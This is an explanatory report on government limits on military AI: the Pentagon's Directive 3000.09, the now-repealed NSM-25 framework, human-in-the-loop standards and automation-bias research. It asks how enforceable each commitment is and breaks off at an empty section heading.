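# Government limits on military AI in targeting, decision support and migration screening, and how far they can be enforced

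## How AI enters targeting, and what makes a commitment enforceable

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, propose targets, compare plans of attack and, in some weapons, select what to hit. Immigration and asylum authorities use related software to sort applications and flag people for closer checks. Governments that adopt these tools have generally promised that a human will remain responsible for the result. They have made these promises in diplomatic declarations, internal military rules, supplier contracts and legislation. How far a promise restrains a government depends on details usually missing from its headline wording, such as which systems it covers, who can change it, and whether anyone outside the chain of command could find out about a breach.

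Most of the promises concern the decision to attack. Armed forces rarely make that decision in a single moment, and AI can enter the process well before an officer approves the attack.

### From finding a target to assessing the damage

Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. Dividing the middle of the cycle more finely helps show what people still decide.

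Analysts begin by finding possible targets. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) summarised a 2016 US manual that defined a target by the function it performs for the enemy. A fuel site, a mobile radar or a terrorist group's chief accountant could qualify. AI is attractive at this step because sensors collect far more data than analysts can look at. Image-recognition software can go through drone video, and other programs can search phone-location data and intelligence files for connections.

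The next step is identification, such as deciding whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher or a man is a fighter. Software can label an object or infer a person's role. Blanchard and Bruun describe programs that nominate someone as a target because data on his daily habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. This is a statistical guess about membership, and nobody can confirm it by examining the image more closely. Object labels can also be wrong, particularly in places unlike those the model was trained on. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

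Staff then assess whether an attack would be lawful and how many civilians it might harm, and choose a weapon and time accordingly. AI can help protect civilians at this stage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes an application from the American software company Palantir, used by the US Air Force, that can scan unstructured data for signs that civilians or civilian infrastructure are at risk. Searching this material by hand takes longer than the targeting cycle usually allows. Companies have also advertised chatbots that suggest which munition to use. It is less clear whether software can itself weigh civilian harm against military gain, the legal balance known as proportionality. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, doubt that engineers can build a safeguard for proportionality into such a system.

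A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the attack. The software has no formal part in this decision, but it may already have selected, ranked and summarised the candidate targets. In ordinary over-reliance on a machine, the officer sees several options and gives too much weight to the recommended one. An essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026) describes a less noticeable problem, the "triage trap", in which the workflow narrows the options before the commander knows that anyone has made a choice.

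During the strike, software may track the target, match it with an available aircraft or missile, or make the final selection itself. Afterwards, AI can compare images and estimate the damage. This assessment deserves more attention than it gets because it should reveal whether the army hit the wrong target. If it relies on the same identification that led to the strike, the army can record a mistake as a success.

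### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. It need not contain AI, and some definitions include landmines. People still set the type of target, the area and the duration, but they do so in advance and in general terms. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action and formally leaves the decision to a person. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase of Blanchard and Bruun's cycle, while decision support can be used in all four phases.

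Suppose a country prohibits any weapon from selecting and engaging a target unless a person has approved that target. Its army is looking for a lorry carrying rockets. In the first case, it launches a drone that circles over a district, matches a passing lorry to a stored profile and dives on it. The launch broke the rule because nobody approved that lorry. In the second case, a program combines drone video with phone-location data, puts the same lorry at the top of a list of sixty, estimates that a strike would kill no civilians and proposes a bomb. An officer with fifty-nine more entries to review reads the summary, sees nothing odd and approves the strike, and a pilot drops the bomb. In both cases, the lorry was carrying vegetables and the same misclassification led to the driver's death. Yet the army followed its rule in the second case, because the officer approved the target and the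 bomb did not select it.

The same equipment can fall on either side of this line, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area before it dives on a target, may also shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an army can in effect use decision support as an autonomous weapon if the operator passively approves whatever the system suggests.

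One possible response is to base the rule on what a system does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without a human supervisor. Their test would cover the program that listed the lorry, but "contributes to" is so broad that it would also cover many other programs. An army required to give special scrutiny to every map layer and data filter may end up not examining any of them closely.

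### How much a person in the loop can catch

Officials usually describe the human role as being in or on the loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches the system and can stop it. A Patriot battery's operator is in the loop in manual mode, and an attentive crew is on the loop in auto-fire mode. A caseworker who signs an asylum refusal drafted by software is also in the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third position, over the loop, for people who set objectives and review results in bulk. It also describes approval turning into rubber-stamping as volume rises, watchers losing vigilance, and bulk reviewers noticing harm to individuals late.

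The two standards that dominate the diplomatic debate both leave open how much human attention is enough. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which sets no fixed amount of human involvement. Campaigners and many other states prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed legal definition.

The psychological concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight greyscale aerial images in succession, each for 650 milliseconds and each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, after which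 participants could keep or change their answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile. Each person did this twelve times. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was in fact random. Participants received no feedback on who had been right, but were reminded that errors could kill children.

In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3 per cent. After the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second, so people would have done better to ignore it. How lifelike the robot was made little difference. When a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box, people still reversed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements.

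The experiment is good evidence that people lean on a machine when they are unsure. It is weaker evidence about officers, since Holbrook and colleagues recruited no military sample and say that their task bears no resemblance to real threat detection. Studies closer to the military have found less deference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong. The public's figure was 18.2 per cent. (These rates count all wrong advice, whereas Holbrook's count only disagreements, so the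 two sets are not directly comparable.)

An Israeli experiment found something closer to the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information closed the gap. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used simulated shoot-or-don't-shoot scenes in Australia and found that AI labels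 had no significant effect in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes.

The results probably differ because some participants had more to check the machine against than others. Holbrook's participants had only the memory of a flashed symbol, while the cadets had the aircraft in front of them and the Australians had a clear view. An officer who must approve a name that software derived from phone records looks more like Holbrook's participants, even with training. The cadets' survey also took a median of twelve minutes, so it is weak evidence of how an officer would handle the two-hundredth nomination of a night shift. Experiments also don't reproduce the career incentives that Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes. A commander who overrules the system and errs may look reckless, while one who follows it can say in his defense that he used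 the most advanced tool available.

### The law that applies with or without AI

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs an attack whatever tool was used to identify the target. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel never joined it, but its core rules on attacks bind them as customary law.

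Distinction means forces may direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations.

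Much of the dispute about AI is over the meaning of that word. In the vegetable lorry case, a civilian's death does not by itself prove a violation. An investigator would ask what the officer could have checked and how long he had. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army which chooses a faster method of targeting cannot then use lack of time as an excuse. This is a strong argument, but it is an interpretation, and a defence ministry's lawyers could answer that speed also saves lives when the target is about to fire.

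The rules also set no limit on the number of lawful attacks. They permit strikes on lawful targets without requiring them, and in the past the labour of finding targets kept the total down. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find fifty in a day. Even if every strike were lawful, the destruction could grow enormously. A commitment to human approval would not limit that growth unless approval was slow.

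Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The state conducts the review itself and the treaty does not oblige it to publish the result. Autonomous weapons clearly fall under this duty, but it is unsettled whether decision-support software does. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that software needs review if it forms part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use weapons, but states have not fully considered the question. Assaad and Dorsey point out that a targeting program could pass such a review and still cause unlawful harm because of how an army uses it. A program's use can also change over time. The US military's Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but operators experimented with it and turned it to targeting, which a review of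 its original function would not have covered.

Legal responsibility for violations falls on people and states, not on software. A commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' war crimes if he knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Assaad and Dorsey stress that this responsibility persists whatever the technology. The state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and owes reparation for violations. But proving a case is difficult. Blanchard and Bruun describe outputs that nobody can fully explain and a "many hands problem", in which designers, data staff and operators each contributed a little. Most war crimes also require intent or knowledge, so an officer who sincerely believed a false output may have committed no crime, even if the state breached its duty to take precautions.

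### Kinds of commitment, by legal force

Governments make their own promises about AI beyond these general rules. The table lists the forms these promises take, from legally weakest to strongest. Its entry for the presidential memorandum is based on the United States.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement or voluntary declaration | Nobody, in law | The government that made it | Criticism, lost trust |
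| Policy directive | The department's staff and forces | The head of the department | Discipline, or a halt to a programme |
| Presidential memorandum | The agencies the president addresses | The president or a successor | Correction from above; rarely a court case |
| Contract | The government and the supplier | Both together, or one side through a right to terminate | Termination, damages, a lawsuit between the two |
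| Statute | Whoever the legislature names | The legislature | Court orders, loss of funds, sometimes prosecution |
| Treaty | The states that join | The parties by amendment; one state by withdrawal | Claims by other states, sometimes an international court |

The order is approximate. Courts can enforce a contract, but usually not a memorandum. However, a contract protects only its two parties, and either may prefer to renegotiate quietly. A treaty ranks highest, but one without inspectors can be easier to ignore than a directive that a dozen officials apply every week. Even a bare statement has effects, and some can be harmful. Human Rights Watch complains that the abstract language of "responsibility" in recent declarations risks obscuring obligations that states already have.

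### Six questions for a pledge

Legal form is therefore only part of what makes a commitment enforceable. Enforceability depends on six things: what the text covers, what legal force it has, who can change it, who checks compliance, what evidence the checkers see, and what happens after a breach.

Suppose a defence minister announces that "a human being will approve every strike our forces carry out with the help of AI", and the ministry puts the sentence into a policy directive. This pledge covers more than the earlier rule, because it applies to the bombing of the lorry as well as to the drone. But the ministry has not defined "help", and the directive applies only within the ministry. The US targeting manual of 2016 was similarly limited, since it bound the Department of Defense but did not cover lethal operations by the Central Intelligence Agency.

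A commitment issued as a ministry directive binds soldiers and officials but gives outsiders no rights. The minister can rewrite it by signing a new version. If it allows waivers, which let an official skip a rule in a given case, a deputy can set it aside for one campaign without changing the published wording. An inspector inside the ministry checks compliance and reports to the minister. This can be useful supervision, but it is not verification, which must be done by someone other than the party bound.

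Suppose the inspector asks for the records. The log lists sixty targets, each approved by a named officer, so the ministry has met its commitment. To learn whether anyone exercised judgment, the inspector would need to know how long each entry stayed open, what source material the officer looked at, how often officers refused, and which possible targets the program had dropped before anyone saw them. The directive does not require the army to record any of this.

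An officer who fired without approval would face discipline, but the officer who approved sixty names in half an hour did not violate the directive. The lorry driver's family cannot invoke the directive either. They would have to show that the strike violated humanitarian law, and the army holds the records they would need.

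## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs how the US armed forces develop and use weapons that can choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the current version, which took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive binds the armed services and the commands that run wars, but not the Central Intelligence Agency. It is department policy, not a statute, so the department's leaders can replace it by signing a new version.

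The 2012 directive was meant "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks, the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* reported at the time. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to control each one by hand, although news reports have since described it in both ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, corrects both descriptions. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

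### What counts as autonomous

The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but only autonomous ones may need approval from the top of the department. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still track the target, time the shot and steer itself to impact.

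A specific target group is something like one particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. An operator who sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley is therefore using an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for leaving the limits of a target group unclear. The directive is more explicit about broad classes of target than the article acknowledges, but the article gives a good example of a hard case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

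The word "intended" in the definition also gives programme managers some room in how they classify a weapon. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by itself but reportedly leaves the final decision to an operator. Its technology would allow an autonomous weapon, but the company's design and operating procedures make it semi-autonomous. The directive counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous, but not one whose managers intend no autonomous mode, even if a software change could add one. Commanders need approval to use or modify such a weapon as an autonomous one, but the directive relies on them to report the change.

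Software that only recommends targets falls outside the directive, which excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". However, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking selected ones. The directive's testing rules therefore apply to those functions when they run on board an armed drone, but not when they run on a server at headquarters and an officer passes the result to a pilot. The directive would not have covered the program that put the vegetable lorry at the top of its list.

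*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to close this gap by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further intervention. An officer intervened before the lorry strike, so this definition would probably not cover that program either. The paper also uses looser wording, any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would cover the program along with much of the software in any headquarters.

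### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who use the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not require anyone to look at a target before an autonomous weapon strikes it.

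The US government has described the vagueness as deliberate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Research Service takes the standard to mean that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, interprets it as requiring that commanders and operators remain able to intervene in a system and override it. The directive's text does not support such a demanding reading. It requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but it treats weapons that an operator can interrupt as only one type of autonomous weapon, which implies that there are others an operator cannot interrupt.

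### One drone's path through the review

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that circles over a valley for two hours, looks for mobile rocket launchers and dives on any it finds. The enemy jams radio links, so nobody will be able to approve the target. Army engineers can start work without permission from the top of the department, because the directive requires senior approval only before "formal development". In smaller programmes, that stage begins only after the preliminary design review. By then the Army may already have prototypes and a contractor eager to continue.

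Three officials must approve the project at that point: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer. They have to verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, limits the consequences of failures and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Much of this would depend on how reliably the drone's camera distinguishes a launcher from a lorry. The officials also need a test plan, a preliminary legal review and a plan for meeting the department's ethical principles for AI. They must also check that the drone will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, the directive requires it to break off or obtain further input from an operator, so with the radio jammed it would have to break off.

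The Army then has to test the drone in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, which for this weapon would mean decoy launchers, camouflage and jamming. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of reliability, but sets no thresholds itself. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

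Before combat units receive the drone, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research chief. This time the Army must have demonstrated that trained operators understand the drone's limits and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. The Army needs both approvals again if it later adds software for hunting fuel lorries and these new targets "substantially differ" from those the officials approved.

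Under the directive, a commander can send a drone into a valley to strike a launcher that nobody sees before the drone hits it. People exercise their judgment earlier, when they choose the valley, a two-hour window and the type of target, and when they decide that the drone is reliable enough. If it hits a vegetable lorry instead, everyone involved may still have followed the directive.

### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

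Many weapons never go through this review, because the directive exempts four classes and does not cover some other systems. The table applies the directive's rules to some examples.

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on one launcher an operator picked | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Drone that hunts any launcher in a valley | Autonomous weapon | Yes, before development and before fielding |
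| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | Supervised defence of a crewed platform | No |
| Gun that protects an uncrewed boat from attacking drones, under supervision | Supervised defence of a deployed uncrewed vessel | No |
| Jammer that picks which enemy radars to disrupt | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Program that ranks launchers for an officer | Not a weapon system, so outside the directive | No |

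The two defensive exemptions apply only when the weapon selects materiel targets, meaning equipment, and an operator can intervene, so an automatic gun that fired at people approaching a base would need the full review. The exemption for bases and crewed platforms is also limited to attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. All exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review, and the directive requires the acquisition chief to ensure that programme offices document why an exemption applies. This gives investigators a record to examine, although the office that benefits from the exemption writes it.

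The Army could also avoid the review through a waiver if it needs its drone quickly. Any of the three under secretaries, or the vice chairman, may ask the deputy secretary of defense for one "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last. A waiver sets aside the senior approvals and their checklists. The duties to test the weapon and review its legality are in other parts of the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply. But the officials who would normally confirm that the Army had carried them out would no longer have to.

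### The case for a flexible rule

The example of the drone in the jammed valley is also the best argument for the Pentagon's approach. A rule that someone must approve each target would make the drone useless there, and jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine. The rule would cause similar trouble for a ship under attack by dozens of missiles, because the crew would have no time to consider each one. In another 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Holbrook and colleagues' experiment with the guessing robot showed that requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that they will exercise judgment.

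Flexible wording may also last longer. Horowitz told NOTUS in June 2026 that the current version was written to adapt to new technology (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). CSIS goes further and argues that indefinite caution has drawbacks too, because Russia learns from every autonomous system it uses in Ukraine. The CSIS paper is inconsistent about how far ahead Russia is, though, stating in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

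These are good reasons not to prescribe the same human role for every weapon, but weaker reasons to leave "appropriate" undefined for a single weapon. The three officials who approved the Army's drone could have put in writing that it may fly only over areas without civilian traffic, or only for half an hour at a time, and an inspector could then have checked whether commanders kept to those limits. The directive requires the officials to verify that judgment is possible and that the drone will stay within the limits its commander intends, but not to publish what level of judgment they considered appropriate, or why.

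### What Congress and the public can find out

Everyone who checks compliance under the directive works for the department. A working group of officials from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the joint staff supports the senior reviewers. On request, it also advises the services on whether a weapon needs review. All its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel. The directive applies to the department's inspector general but gives that office no specific task. Some of the internal checkers have real access. The director of operational test and evaluation, for example, approves the operational test plans for major programmes and can order further testing after a software change. The directive names no penalty for a breach, so enforcement depends on ordinary military discipline and officials' power to withhold approval.

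The Pentagon has disclosed very little about how the process works in practice. In 2019, when the directive was about seven years old, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet noted that this could mean either that no weapon had met the conditions for review or that the department had granted waivers to those that did. The department became even less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

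Congress now gets more information under three provisions of the NDAA, the yearly defence policy law. The 2024 act requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain it. The 2025 act requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, section 1061 of the 2026 act, became law in December 2025 and added a permanent duty to the US Code as section 130g of title 10. The secretary must notify the committees in writing within 30 days after any waiver is issued. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Section 1061 also requires the yearly reports to include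 information on legal reviews.

This writes one part of the policy into law, so the secretary cannot cancel the duty to notify by rewriting the directive. But the notice can arrive a month after the waiver, by which time the Army could have used its drone in combat. The section gives the committees no power to block the waiver, though they could hold hearings or cut the programme's funding. A more serious gap is that section 1061 doesn't cover exemptions. If the Army misclassified its drone as semi-autonomous, there would be no senior review to waive and nothing to report, so the committees would have to discover the error some other way.

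### The order to rewrite the directive

The future of the human-judgment standard was already in dispute before the White House ordered a rewrite. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a January memo on speeding up AI adoption had "apparently removed" the requirement. But the Congressional Research Service still described it as current policy later that month, and omitting the requirement from the memo did not repeal the directive that contains it. Human Rights Watch had better grounds for worrying about the priority the memo gave to speed and military dominance.

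On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a broader memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The department must also review the directive every year to keep up with what AI systems can do. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons stay within the chain of command and operational authorities.

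Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to question whether a 90-day rewrite allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops (Gallego, 2026). His main concern was friendly fire and harm to allies or to civilians in countries that host US bases. The United States could lose access to a base after such an accident, and Gallego pointed out that this gives adversaries a reason to provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that he also asked how the new version would deal with targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which the current version does not cover. Hegseth had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS about a week later. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to insist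 on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions to use force. Senators were already working on a bill with such provisions.

No new text was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the rewrite or what it changes. If the department did issue a new version, the 2024 act required it to tell the defence committees within 30 days, but not the public. The waiver law would still apply, since it covers "any successor directive", but it would be of little use if the new version abolished the senior review, because officials would then have nothing to waive.

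Meanwhile the department is creating a command for the weapons that the directive governs, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and have "service-like authorities", such as powers over acquisition. The directive currently requires the armed services, the special operations command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. If the new command developed its own drones, it would still need the approvals, but the rewritten directive would have to specify who in the command must apply for them.

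### A new targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, *Joint Targeting*, without announcing it. The change became public only when the news agency Bloomberg reported it in late June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in French. Under the existing procedures, a human operator initiates each action. The revised doctrine envisages systems in which AI could start certain steps of the targeting process while a person supervises. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and drew on lessons from military operations.

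How large a change this is depends on which steps the AI may start. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a commentary by the software company SoftwareSeni, describes commanders overseeing strikes that AI has initiated, with perhaps seconds to veto them. Amoussou's summary supports a more cautious reading. Software that sends a surveillance drone to take a second look at a suspicious vehicle would also be starting a step, and few people would object to that. In either case, the person would be on the loop for that step rather than in it.

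Officials have described the human role in firmer terms. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Another told NOTUS in June that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that Directive 3000.09 maintains this.

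Cooper's promise is compatible with the new doctrine if AI starts only the earlier steps and a person still decides on the strike. The assurance to Bloomberg was about the tools in use at the time, whereas the doctrine is also about later ones. The statement to NOTUS is wrong about the directive, which sets out how to approve weapons that attack without anyone in the loop. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was more candid. According to The Washington Times (2024), he told a symposium organised by his office in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop for every decision an autonomous system makes.

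The safeguards around Directive 3000.09 do little to determine what the doctrine in *Joint Targeting* permits. Targeting software that is not part of a weapon does not need senior approval, and the Pentagon must notify Congress of changes to the directive but not to the doctrine. The Pentagon has not released the new doctrine, so the public can read only the 2018 edition.

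## The 2024 US list of forbidden national-security uses and its repeal

Directive 3000.09 does not cover targeting software that runs at a headquarters, but another set of US rules did for just over nineteen months. President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, together with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework listed nine uses of AI that agencies had to avoid and set minimum safeguards for a wider group of risky uses. President Trump ended both documents on 5 June 2026 with a single sentence in NSPM-11, which also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

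NSM-25 was a presidential instruction to federal agencies. It carried out a section of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) explains. It applied to the intelligence community, including the CIA, and to other departments when they used AI in a "national security system", the legal term for computer systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons and similar purposes. A separate civilian memorandum covered AI elsewhere in the government.

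The list could be changed without the president's signature. Under NSM-25 (White House, 2024), the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a group of officials one level below the cabinet, approved the framework and could revise it. The framework let department heads add prohibitions for their own agencies but not remove any.

### The nine prohibitions

The list barred agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do nine things. An agency that produced one of these results by accident could argue that it had not broken the rule, although a separate sentence prohibited uses of AI that violate domestic or international law. Most entries also contained a word or phrase that narrowed them, as the table shows for six of the nine.

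| Agencies could not use AI to | Narrowing words | What the entry still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their legal rights | "solely" | Tracking a protester whom the agency also suspects of a crime |
| Suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" | Whatever existing law permits |
| Disadvantage people because of ethnicity, sex, religion and similar traits | "unlawfully" | Whatever existing law permits |
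| Infer a person's emotional state | "except for a lawful and justified reason" | Health monitoring of staff who consent |
| Infer religion, ethnicity, politics and similar traits from biometric data | "solely" | Combining a face image with travel records |
| Issue intelligence reports based only on AI output | "without sufficient warnings" | The same report with a warning |

The other three prohibitions concerned civilian casualties, immigration decisions and nuclear weapons.

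The casualty rule barred agencies from using AI before a strike to estimate collateral damage and casualties, "including identifying the presence of noncombatants", unless they had tested the system rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life. Trained staff responsible for such estimates also had to oversee it, "exercising appropriate levels of judgment and care".

An American agency using the program from the vegetable lorry example would have had to meet both conditions, because the program predicted that the strike would kill no civilians. If engineers had tested it only in forests, the agency would have had trouble defending its use in a desert. The approving officer's signature would not have been enough unless the officer was trained in casualty estimates and responsible for them. But the error that killed the driver might still have gone unnoticed. The program predicted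 no civilian deaths because it had classified him as a fighter, and a specialist could check the bomb's blast radius against every nearby house without noticing this. Arguably, labelling the driver a fighter was a finding about "the presence of noncombatants" and needed the same testing. The framework did not settle the point, and it defined "appropriate levels of judgment" no more precisely than Directive 3000.09 does.

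On immigration, agencies could not use AI to "adjudicate or otherwise render a final determination" of a person's classification, including refugee or asylum status, or of their admission to the United States. Because the ban covered only final determinations, software could still score an asylum claim, flag the applicant as a security threat and draft the refusal, as long as an official made the decision. A second tier of rules applied when AI "controls or significantly influences" an immigration outcome. These rules required agencies to guard against over-reliance on the software, but not to tell applicants it had been used. Federal employees were better protected, since agencies were supposed to notify them if AI had informed a decision against them at work and, where practicable, offer a way to dispute it.

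The immigration prohibition was also narrower than it looks, because it applied only to national security systems. Ordinary software for handling asylum cases would normally have come under the civilian rules.

The nuclear prohibition was the firmest of the three. Agencies could not use AI to replace the human in the loop at any step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This covered more than the launch itself. If an officer's judgment about whether a radar track was a missile counted as critical to informing the president, AI could help analyse the track but could not replace the officer. The framework did not define "critical", and it could not ensure that the officer would disagree with the machine when the machine was wrong. With minutes to decide and little independent evidence, the officer would be in much the same position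 as the participants in Holbrook's drone experiment.

### Safeguards for high-impact uses

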